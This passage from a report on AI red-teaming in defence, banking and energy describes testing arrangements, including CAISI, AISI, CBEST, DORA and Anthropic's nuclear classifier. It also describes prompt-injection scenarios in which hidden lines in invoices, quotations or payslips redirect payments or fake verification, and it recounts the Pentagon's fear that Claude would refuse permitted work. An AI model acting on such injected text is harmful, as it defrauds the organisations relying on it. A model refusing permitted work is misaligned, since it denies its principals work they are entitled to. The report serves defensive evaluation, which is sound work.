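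Giving testers a helpful-only model creates its own risk, because criminals would want to steal it. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank whose project had support from Google, proposes common tiers of access for outside evaluators, with security controls for each tier. AISI has been tightening the security of its dangerous-capability tests since the summer's incidents, and acknowledged in October that work remained.

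Restricting access to dangerous biological AI programs may become less effective as models improve, because agents could rebuild the programs from published papers. When SecureBio asked agents to do this for specialised programs, the helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the originals' performance, up from 69% for Sol. Another safeguard is to leave hazardous data out of a model's training. AISI found that this worked for openly available protein models, but that further training could undo it.

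The last step is to control what is published. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the novices' trial before authorising its publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped to fund the trial, had one representative on that board. OpenAI wrote an internal report on Astra's safeguards for the executives who approved the launch, and released a summary without the details that could help an attacker. A government considering Astra for sensitive work would have good reason to ask for the full report.

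## How do private testers work with national security bodies?

National security bodies work with private companies mainly by hiring firms to help assess AI systems, testing developers' models under voluntary agreements, telling companies which threats to look for, and paying for research into testing methods. Outsiders can usually learn who is involved in these arrangements, but rarely what the testing found.

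| Role of the public body | Example | What each side supplied | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Ministry of Defence and Deloitte | The ministry pays, and Deloitte provides assurance staff | The ministry. The public can see the contract notice |
| Joint tester | CAISI and five AI developers | The developers provide models, and government evaluators test them | The developer and parts of government. CAISI used to publish some reports |
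| Source of threat information | The US National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic | The agency provided testers and a list of warning signs, and Anthropic provided models and engineers | Both sides. Anthropic published some scores |
| Funder | The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) and Advai | DASA paid, and Advai developed attacks on image recognition | Both sides. DASA published a description without success rates |

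### Hiring a firm

A client has the most control because it decides what to test and who reads the report. The Ministry of Defence does not appear to have published which systems Deloitte has assessed under its assurance contract or what the firm concluded. More is known about SpecterOps' work on AISI's hardest simulated network because AISI published the results.

Besides a contract with the client, the tester needs information from whoever built the system. The Alan Turing Institute recommends that national security bodies write contract clauses obliging AI suppliers to share this information. The institute admits that its method depends on suppliers who may be reluctant to tell the government everything relevant. A ministry should therefore agree these clauses before it buys the system, while the supplier still wants the sale.

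The client must also settle who owns the tests. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence recommends that contracts make clear who owns the data, algorithms, models and tests. If the ministry owns a set of hostile test documents, it can reuse them after every update without paying again. If the testing firm owns them, it can use them to look for the same weakness in other clients' systems, but it keeps a working attack on a military system.

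### Testing a developer's model under an agreement

CAISI made its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

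The agreements let the government test models before and after public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's announcement does not specify whether a developer can delay or edit a report before publication.

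CAISI's position has since weakened. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has no permanent director. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has stopped publishing its research and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office.

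Critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The new reporting line probably does not explain why reports are missing, since Congress was already asking about them in August. Without the reports, a ministry thinking of buying a model cannot learn what CAISI found in it, although the model's developer still can.

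The centre still publishes guidance. On October 16 it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want developers to have independent outside evaluators check their controls. They also ask companies to report incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA. Companies can decline, but their reports would give the two agencies early warning of failures that private testers see first.

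AISI works under similar voluntary agreements, but its work is harder because none of the main developers is based in Britain. In September 2026 news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. AISI also disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

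AISI evidently had access to some OpenAI models after that, because its December results covered GPT-6.2 Astra. But a British ministry should not be reassured if AISI has issued no warning about a model, because AISI may never have been able to test it.

### The nuclear partnership

Much nuclear weapons knowledge is classified, so in April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment.

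The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

The NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of these from examples that the NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent back the results. The NNSA checked whether the labels were right, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

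In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless prompts could plausibly flag none of those 80. In real use, almost every conversation is harmless, so even a 1% false-alarm rate could produce far more false alarms than real threats.

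Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic and found some false alarms. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concludes that the classifier works well on real conversations but gives no error rates for them.

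Anthropic published the classifier's test scores, but not the list of warning signs or the faults that the NNSA's red team found. It also planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership behind the classifier as an effort to find safe ways to deploy Claude in top secret environments, a broader aim than preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

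It is unclear whether the partnership still exists. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the NNSA is part of a federal department. The order may not have covered testing a model for dangers, as opposed to relying on it for work. Meanwhile, CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* explains that the administration wants the national laboratories, which helped build the classifier, to work more closely with leading AI companies.

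### Paying for better tests

DASA paid Advai to develop a method of attacking image recognition, whereas a client pays for a judgement about a particular system. Advai can develop the method on publicly available models without seeing any military system, which makes the work easier to start than a classified test. But someone else must later check whether the attacks work on equipment the armed forces use.

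Advai's relationship with the Ministry of Defence now goes beyond research, because the firm runs the tests for the ministry's AI Model Arena. A funder has good reasons to want this, but it means that a ministry that funded a firm's research on attacks can end up using the same firm's methods to choose between suppliers, without the public having seen how reliable those methods are.

### Clearance for people and buildings

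A firm needs cleared staff before it can test a system that handles secret material. In Britain, people with regular access to SECRET information usually need Security Check clearance, and those who regularly work with TOP SECRET information need Developed Vetting. Even with clearance, staff may see only the information they need for their work.

The firm's premises need clearance too, called Facility Security Clearance (formerly List X), if it will hold material there at SECRET or above. A government department or an existing contractor has to sponsor the firm for a particular contract, so it cannot apply in the hope of winning work. The client also sends a security aspects letter, which sets out which parts of the contract are classified and at what level. For an AI test, the letter should cover the prompts, the model's outputs and the logs of successful attacks, which may be more sensitive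 than the documents the system normally reads.

These rules favour firms that already do defence work. A small company with the best attacks on language models may have no cleared office and only one or two cleared staff. It can work as a subcontractor to a cleared firm, or send its cleared staff to the client's site to use the client's computers. Either arrangement takes time to set up, and a tester on an unfamiliar closed network cannot easily download a missing tool.

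### When the model itself is classified

Under paragraph 168 of JSP 936, a model that the Ministry of Defence or a supplier develops using classified data must have at least the same classification as that data. Teams must also consider whether combining the data justifies a higher level. The practical reason is that a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

The army depot's assistant drafts orders for spare parts using a commercial model that reads stock levels from a database, so the database may be SECRET while the model is not. If the contractor instead trained the model further on five years of the army's SECRET orders, the model would become SECRET. Even if each order were harmless by itself, thousands of them might show which vehicles the army struggles to repair, and so justify a higher classification for the model.

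The depot's testers would then have to work where the model is. If the language models they use to rewrite attacks and grade answers normally run on a company's public servers, they would need to install copies on the classified network or work without them. The copies would need powerful computers that the client may not have.

Governments have started to build such facilities. In June 2026 the NNSA announced a cloud computing service, developed with Amazon Web Services, for information classified as Secret/Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). "Restricted Data" is the US legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons. The NNSA presents the service as part of modernising its computing rather than as an AI laboratory, but testing a large model against real weapons information would require a similar system.

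### Reporting to people who cannot see everything

The engineers who have to fix a weakness may not be cleared to see the evidence for it, so testers can write more than one version of their findings. At the depot, testers might write in the full report that a hidden line in a supplier's email made the assistant order the wrong brake part for a vehicle due to deploy in March. They could tell the contractor's uncleared engineers that hidden text in a converted document can change a part number, and give them an invented document that reproduces the fault.

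The shorter version is often enough to fix the fault, but it can leave out a detail the attack depends on. If the attack worked only because the real part number resembled another one, the invented document might not reproduce the attack, and the engineers could conclude that there was nothing to fix. Someone who can see both versions should therefore check that the attack still works with the invented document before sending it, and later test the repair against the original.

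### Testing without the operational data

A firm can do much of the work without seeing real data. The client gives it a copy of the system filled with invented records, the firm develops attacks on the copy, and the client's cleared staff then try those attacks on the real system. The firm gets back only a list of the attacks that worked.

Suppose the firm writes 60 hostile documents and 12 of them produce false orders on the copy. The depot's staff replay all 60 on a secure test version of the real system. Nine of the 12 work again, and four of the 48 that failed on the copy now succeed. The success rates are similar, at 20% on the copy and 22% on the real system. But the tests on the copy gave the engineers three attacks that don't work on the real system and missed four that do. If the staff had replayed only the 12 successes, they would not have found those four.

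The firm also loses the chance to adapt its attacks. CAISI hijacked one agent far more often after tailoring its attacks to the model, but a firm that receives only a list cannot see why a document failed or how close it came to working. The client could return more detail, such as which filter stopped each document, after removing anything secret. But each review takes time, and an attacker would not have to wait for it.

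Invented data can mislead in less obvious ways. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence warns that an AI system may respond to features of the data that a person would not notice, so teams should check synthetic data for such features. If all the depot's invented delivery notes come from one clean template, the document converter may handle them perfectly but fail on real notes with stamps and handwriting. The policy also requires teams to analyse and reduce the effect of any differences between the test environment and the final one. The nuclear classifier's invented prompts also differed from real use, because they were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, while many real conversations were neither.

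Sometimes the tester keeps the data secret. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that evaluates models on sequestered data. Withholding the data helps prevent suppliers from tuning their products to the test. This approach would also suit a ministry that wants to compare products on realistic material without giving it to every bidder.

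### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Even when testers and armed forces agree about how a model behaves, they may disagree about what its developer should allow. The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 and signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million that July. By September, the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it agreed to drop every restriction except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

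In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions but argued that some uses go beyond what today's technology can do safely and reliably, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wanted to be able to use AI against a drone swarm without calling Amodei for permission.

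Trump's order to federal agencies followed on February 27. Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously kept for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and banned military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced its own agreement for the Pentagon's classified network the same night. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included principles on human responsibility for weapons and against mass surveillance. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump directs U.S. agencies to toss Anthropic’s AI* reported that it was not immediately clear how these differed from the limits Anthropic had wanted. The Pentagon may therefore have objected more to a supplier being able to enforce the limits than to the limits themselves.

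In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures that month and ruled for Anthropic in August on four of its five claims. She found that the government had acted mainly to punish the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. She also rejected the idea that Anthropic could tamper with Claude remotely after delivery. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she found that the company had no backdoor access to models already installed in national security systems.

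Lin also thought the Pentagon's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to make the company provide its technology. The military also kept using Claude in its campaign against Iran, as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* noted in March.

The Pentagon won the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that it could exclude Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority reasoned that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse work that the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" the company's noble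 intentions, but they held that the law depends on a company's actions, whatever its motives.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem. Lin focused mostly on the government's motives and procedure, and on whether Anthropic could interfere after delivery, while the appeals court focused on restrictions that Anthropic builds in before delivery. Testing could help with those restrictions, for example by giving Claude several hundred tasks that the contract permits and counting the refusals. The Pentagon could then freeze the tested version and run it on its own network. But a test of today's version would not show what Anthropic might build into the next one, and no test can settle whether a private company should be able to set such limits.

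Both sides have a reasonable case. An army cannot plan around a tool that might stop working in the middle of an operation, and voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not a company's chief executive. However, a developer may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable, and it should be free to decline a contract. The Pentagon could have bought another product without trying to cut Anthropic off from thousands of other companies. The trade group CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the appeals ruling troubling and warns of more uncertainty for contractors, though CCIA's members sell to the government and have an interest in the outcome.

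Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. On November 18, the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018.

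The Pentagon has not softened its position. On November 20 Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks, including his claim that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those exclusions are much broader than the two restrictions in Anthropic's petition, and the published accounts do not resolve the difference.

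While the ban stands, a private testing firm also cannot use Claude in its work for the Pentagon, including to write attacks or grade results. Government testers can lose access to a model too. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). A security body that depends on one developer's model should keep a second one ready and know how switching would change its results.

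### Whether the findings should stay secret

Some secrecy is easy to justify. If the NNSA published its list of warning signs, someone seeking help with a nuclear weapon would know which words to avoid. Publishing a weakness before engineers fixed it would help attackers, and describing a threat could expose the spy or intercepted message that revealed it. Developers might also stop giving CAISI and AISI access to unreleased models if they expected every fault to be made public.

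The argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot find the mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should have verifiable evidence about important AI systems rather than having to take them on "institutional faith". Lawmakers made a related complaint in August, when the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc", according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

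The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how secrecy can also harm the body that relies on it. Judge Lin found that the department's risk assessment contained a basic misunderstanding of how Anthropic's technology works. She said the company could have "readily dispelled" it if anyone had asked before the decision (quoted in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). To avoid such mistakes without publishing anything, a security body can show the technical part of an assessment to the supplier and to a cleared expert who did not help write it.

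## What changes when the client is a bank or an energy company?

Financial regulators can ask a large bank to let professional attackers into its live systems without almost any of its staff knowing. Energy companies do more of their testing on copies of their control equipment, because a careless test on the real equipment can cut off gas or electricity. Both industries developed these methods to deal with intruders, but an AI system can also do serious damage when nobody has broken in.

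### How British regulators test a bank

The British scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014. The Bank of England runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), its arm that supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. CBEST uses threat-led penetration testing, in which testers study who would plausibly want to attack a firm, then imitate those attackers.

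A hypothetical bank's business payments department uses an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads invoices and emails from corporate customers and prepares payments for a clerk to approve. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for participating firms, divides a test into four phases.

The first phase takes about six weeks. The regulator writes to the bank, which has 40 working days to get in touch. (A bank can also volunteer, and a regulator can ask for a test after an incident.) The bank then forms a control group of a few senior people, who manage the risk and are the only staff allowed to know about the test. The regulator picks the services to examine, such as payments. The control group proposes the systems behind them, and the two sides agree what the attackers will try to do, such as altering a payment. The assistant therefore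 becomes a target only if someone recognises that payments depend on it.

Next, a threat intelligence company spends about ten weeks working out who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it from outside. The company turns this research into scenarios. In one, a criminal gang takes over a customer's email account and sends the bank invoices containing hidden instructions for the assistant.

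Penetration testers then carry out the scenarios over about 14 weeks. They use the live systems that serve real customers, unless there is a legal or ethical obstacle. For the payments assistant, they might send an invoice with a hidden line that changes the account number to one the bank secretly controls. The control group can halt the test at any time if it threatens to damage a system or disrupt a service. Because the security staff don't know about the test, it also shows whether they notice the attack and how they respond, which a test on a copy of the system could not show.

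The last phase takes about four weeks. The bank finishes its repair plan, the testers report on how the exercise went, and the regulator supervises the repairs. The whole process takes nine to 12 months on average, long enough for the assistant's supplier to replace the model. If that happened, the bank would have to resend the successful invoices to find out whether its repair plan still addressed the right weakness.

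A live test is a poor way to measure an attack success rate. The testers might send only ten hostile invoices, because hundreds would alert the staff whose reactions they want to see. If all ten failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, by the earlier calculation for tests in which no attack succeeds. The bank would do better to try thousands of invoices on a copy of the assistant and save a few of the best for the live test.

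CBEST has unusual safeguards against overly favourable results. The Bank of England expects testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has left a vulnerable system out of scope, warned its security staff or pressed for a positive report. The bank must report testers who manipulate the process. The threat intelligence company and the testing company must both hold CBEST accreditation and employ people who have passed specialist examinations. Those examinations cover threat intelligence and simulated attacks, so a bank with an AI system in scope should ask separately about the testers' experience with language models.

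The regulator receives the findings without personal data or technical details such as system names. It can also request the testers' drafts and supporting material, which would be useful if a summary left out the wording of a hostile invoice. The public gets only general lessons from groups of tests, in reports such as the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025). According to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, the 2025 analysis found that firms often failed to configure their systems securely. An attacker may not need to trick the payments assistant if the server behind it is badly configured.

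### The European Union's version

The EU has a similar scheme under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). A&O Shearman's *European Commission adopts Delegated Regulation on RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025) explains that DORA required regulators to base these rules on TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's existing framework for such tests.

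Under DORA, a public authority decides which financial firms must be tested, normally at least every three years and with at least 12 weeks of active attack. As in Britain, an outside company supplies threat intelligence, a red team attacks live systems, and a small control team inside the firm manages the risk. Some firms may use their own staff as the red team, but they must hire outsiders for every third test, and the largest banks must do so every time. Afterwards, attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the authority issues a certificate so that other EU countries can accept the result.

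Two of the EU rules could help when a test covers AI. The firm must choose at least three scenarios, and one may involve a threat that nobody has yet carried out, so testers can try a new attack on an AI agent before criminals do. DORA also allows several firms to jointly test a technology supplier they share, if separate tests might disrupt the supplier's other customers. Many banks may rely on the same few language models, so a joint test could save them from each paying to find the same weakness.

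### Wrong answers without an intruder

Suppose the same bank has a model that decides who gets a loan. The model was trained on data from years when interest rates were low, and now predicts that 2% of borrowers will fail to repay when the true figure is 3%. If the bank lends to 20,000 people, it will have 200 more defaults than it expected and, at £6,000 each, lose an extra £1.2 million. No attacker caused this loss, so the bank could do very well in a threat-led test and still keep losing money.

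The bank will at least notice those losses eventually. Wrongful refusals are much harder to notice, because someone who never received a loan cannot show that they would have repaid it. The bank could check whether refused applicants later repaid loans from other lenders, or approve a small random sample of borderline cases and see whether they repay. A team of hackers would not normally do this kind of statistical work.

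The PRA has a separate policy for such errors, SS1/23. It expects banks to list their models, rate the risk of each and have someone independent of the developers check them. The policy covers only banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, which leaves out many smaller lenders.

Banks are still working out how to apply SS1/23 to language models. In a June discussion, members of the AI Consortium, which the Bank of England and the FCA run with industry, reported that banks often classify generative AI as high risk under the policy, which makes it difficult to match the controls to the use (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). That concern is reasonable for a tool that tidies up internal emails, but less so for an assistant that prepares payments. Members also wanted banks to test the whole system as well as its parts, since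 a supplier may update one model without changing the others.

Some attacks could get past both penetration testing and model validation. An applicant might upload a payslip containing a prompt injection that tells the bank's AI to treat the income as verified. A penetration tester looking for a way into the network may not try this, and the people who validate the model may miss it if they test only with past applications from honest customers. A threat-led test could include the payslip as a scenario, but threat intelligence relies heavily on what real attackers have already done, so it may be slow to include a new trick. The bank should assign this test to a particular team, because otherwise the penetration testers and the validators will probably each assume that the other has done it.

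### AI Live Testing

In October 2025 the FCA began AI Live Testing, a voluntary scheme for financial firms that are nearly ready to put an AI system on the market. Its technical partner is Advai, the specialist tester that also runs the Ministry of Defence's AI Model Arena. Faculty says in *FCA to pilot ‘AI Live Testing’ initiative* that it helped to scope the scheme. "Live" here refers to real market conditions, whereas in CBEST live testing means attacking systems in use without warning the staff.

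The first round received 52 applications, according to Advai (2025). The FCA chose seven firms: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. In April 2026 the FCA (2026) added eight more: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Lloyds Banking Group (again through Scottish Widows). Firms in this group are testing uses such as investment support, credit score insights, money laundering detection and payments made by AI agents.

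Each firm goes through three stages, which the FCA calls discovery, framework validation and AI system testing. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, explains in *AI Live Testing* that the FCA examines the whole system in use, not only the model. Towers describes the scheme as shared evaluation with technical and regulatory support. This differs considerably from independent red teaming, so a firm should not present its participation as proof that its system resisted attack.

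The FCA has not yet published an evaluation of the scheme. It expected testing to finish by the end of 2026 and a report to follow in the first quarter of 2027. On 19 October it released *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice that draws partly on AI Live Testing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 short case studies and notes that they create no new requirements. The FCA also drew on ordinary supervision and discussions with industry, so these findings are not the results of the tests.

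National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes several problems that matter to anyone buying tests. Some firms accepted a supplier's assurances without checking them, although they remain responsible for AI services they outsource. One firm built a product around a single model and had to redesign the product when that model was retired. Others deployed AI before deciding who was accountable for it, so they had no clear way to escalate risks that emerged. A tester who found a serious fault at such a firm might have nobody with the authority to act on it.

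In a more encouraging example, a firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints. Before deployment, it tried the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. The test was cheap, and it measured clarity to consumers, which a security specialist would not have measured.

In a separate review, the FCA found that firms were using AI to find cyber flaws faster than they could deal with them, as reported in MLex's *Financial firms struggle to address AI-discovered cyber flaws, UK FCA says* (2026). A bank that buys automated red teaming should therefore set aside engineers' time for repairs, since otherwise the main result will be a longer list of unfixed flaws.

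Demand for tests of AI agents is likely to grow. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, in which 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. These firms may not be typical of the sector. The FCA also plans to extend its major-incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses, so it would learn of faults that tests had missed.

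### Why a test can cause an outage

An energy company has offices and payment systems like a bank's and can test them in much the same way. It also has operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes such as opening a gas valve or a circuit breaker. Some of the controllers are decades old, and their makers designed them to receive a few predictable messages from trusted machines. A security tester's network scan may send thousands of unexpected messages to find out which devices respond. A modern office server can usually handle the traffic, but an old controller may freeze, and the equipment it controls may then stop or keep running unsupervised.

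In 2005, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, collected examples of security tests that had disrupted industrial equipment. A gas company hired testers to examine its office network, but they strayed into the connected control system and locked it up. The company could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours. At another site, a simple scan made a nine-foot robotic arm swing round, and the person in the room was lucky to be out of reach.

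A valid command at the wrong moment can do lasting damage. In 2007 Idaho National Laboratory deliberately wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers out of step with the grid. The laboratory could do this because the generator was expendable. An electricity company cannot run the same test on a working power station.

Testing an AI system can also cause harm less directly, when someone acts on the system's advice. Suppose an electricity network company uses AI to recommend how much power each transformer can carry, based on readings from temperature sensors. If a tester feeds false readings into the live system to see whether it will recommend an overload, and an engineer follows the advice, a transformer may overheat. Replacing a large transformer can take more than a year.

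### Simulators, replicas and advice

The tester can start with a simulator, software that calculates how electricity would flow through the network. She can try thousands of false readings overnight and see which ones lead to dangerous advice. In 2020 RTE, which operates France's high-voltage grid, helped to run a public competition in which AI agents had to keep a simulated grid working while an opposing program disconnected power lines. The contest showed how adversarial testing can be done without risking a blackout. However, the opponent did not feed the agents false data, so the contest tested how they coped with damage more than how easily an intruder could mislead them.

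A simulator may also leave out the quirks of real equipment. For a more realistic test, engineers can connect real controllers to a computer that imitates the rest of the network. The controllers respond as they would in a substation, but no customers depend on them. This costs more, and a company can seldom afford to copy all its equipment.

North American grid rules require operators of the most important control systems to probe them for vulnerabilities at least once every three years, where technically feasible. Operators may use a test environment, but they must then record how it differs from the real one and how they allowed for the differences. These rules cover conventional cybersecurity, but a report on the transformer adviser should include the same kind of record.

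The company can also run the AI system on a copy of live data, sent over a one-way connection so that nothing can travel back to the controls. Engineers compare the system's advice with what the control room did, but nobody acts on it. This reveals ordinary mistakes that a simulator might miss, but it may take a long time. If dangerous overloads occur about twice a year on average, a three-month trial has roughly a 61% chance of containing none. Real attacks may be rarer still, so the tester has to add false readings to the copied data.

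After that, the company might let control-room engineers see the advice while leaving every decision to them. This limits what the AI can do directly, but bad advice can still cause harm. An engineer who has received good advice 500 times may not question the next recommendation, particularly during a night shift. Testers should therefore test the engineers too, by inserting wrong advice into a training simulator and counting how often they reject it.

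### What governments tell energy companies

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies included the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They want operators to keep people responsible for safety and make sure a system can fail safely.

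CISA and its partners name two risks that apply to the transformer adviser. One is drift, in which a model gradually stops matching the physical process it represents. If the cooling fans wear out, a transformer will run hotter at the same load, and advice based on its old behaviour will be too optimistic. Like the outdated credit model, the adviser can then be dangerously wrong without any attacker. The company needs to check it again after maintenance and equipment changes, even if the software has not changed.

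The agencies are also concerned that AI could bypass a safety process. A transformer normally has a separate protective device that disconnects it if it overheats. Testers should confirm on a replica that the AI system cannot alter or delay this device. If the protection works, a successful attack may cause a local power cut, which is still a failure for customers but much less serious than a fire.

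In Great Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. It covers governance, risk management and staff skills, and asks companies to match their precautions to the risk. The guidance describes good practice but does not set up a national programme of simulated attacks like CBEST. Ofgem can inspect the cybersecurity of essential energy companies under regulations from 2018, but an inspection can confirm that a company has good security procedures without showing that its AI system can withstand false sensor readings.

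### Banks and energy companies compared with defence

| | Defence | Banking | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can require a test | The Ministry of Defence, for systems it builds or buys | UK regulators can request a CBEST test. EU authorities can require one under DORA | Ofgem can order security inspections. North American grid rules require regular vulnerability assessments |
| What failure can cost | Lives, a failed mission or exposed secrets | Customers' money, unfair refusals or disruption across the financial system | Power cuts, injuries or damaged equipment |
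| Whether live testing is allowed | If the system's owner authorises it, but a secure copy is often safer | Yes. CBEST and DORA normally expect it | Sometimes, with great care. Replicas and simulators are safer for control equipment |
| Who sees the report | Cleared people who need it. Suppliers may get a shorter version | The firm and its regulator. The public sees general lessons from CBEST | Mainly the company, and regulators when they ask |

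Banks can accept live testing partly because they can often reverse a false payment, while a failure at an energy company could cause an explosion and do permanent harm. Defence clients need different kinds of test because they use AI both in offices and in weapons. An army could reasonably test a payroll assistant live, as a bank would, but software that steers a vehicle needs something closer to the energy company's replica.

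Regulators' power to demand tests has produced little public evidence about AI. Neither CBEST nor AI Live Testing appears to have produced a public attack success rate for a named bank's AI system. For energy, the French competition provides a public test in a simulator, but not a red-team result for an AI system that a company relies on.

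## How do findings become a decision to deploy?

A red team can show how an AI system fails. Engineers reproduce each failure, fix what they can and test the repairs. Someone with authority over the system, rather than the red team, then decides whether the organisation should accept the remaining risk and use the system.

### Reproducing and rating a failure

Suppose the army depot's testers also hide a line in a quotation for fuel pumps that gives a new bank account for the supplier. The assistant that drafts orders for spare parts copies the account number into the order form's payee field, which determines where the army sends the money. The depot's definition of a false order covers only the part, quantity, supplier and price, so it doesn't include this failure. The testers still report it immediately, because it could send public money to a criminal.

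To reproduce the failure, the testers load a clean copy of the assistant with the same model version, instructions and filters, and submit the quotation 20 times. The false account appears in 17 drafts. When they remove the hidden line, it appears in none. They delete other parts of the document one at a time to find out what the attack depends on. The contractor's engineers repeat the attack on their own copy to check that it didn't depend on a fault in the testers' setup.

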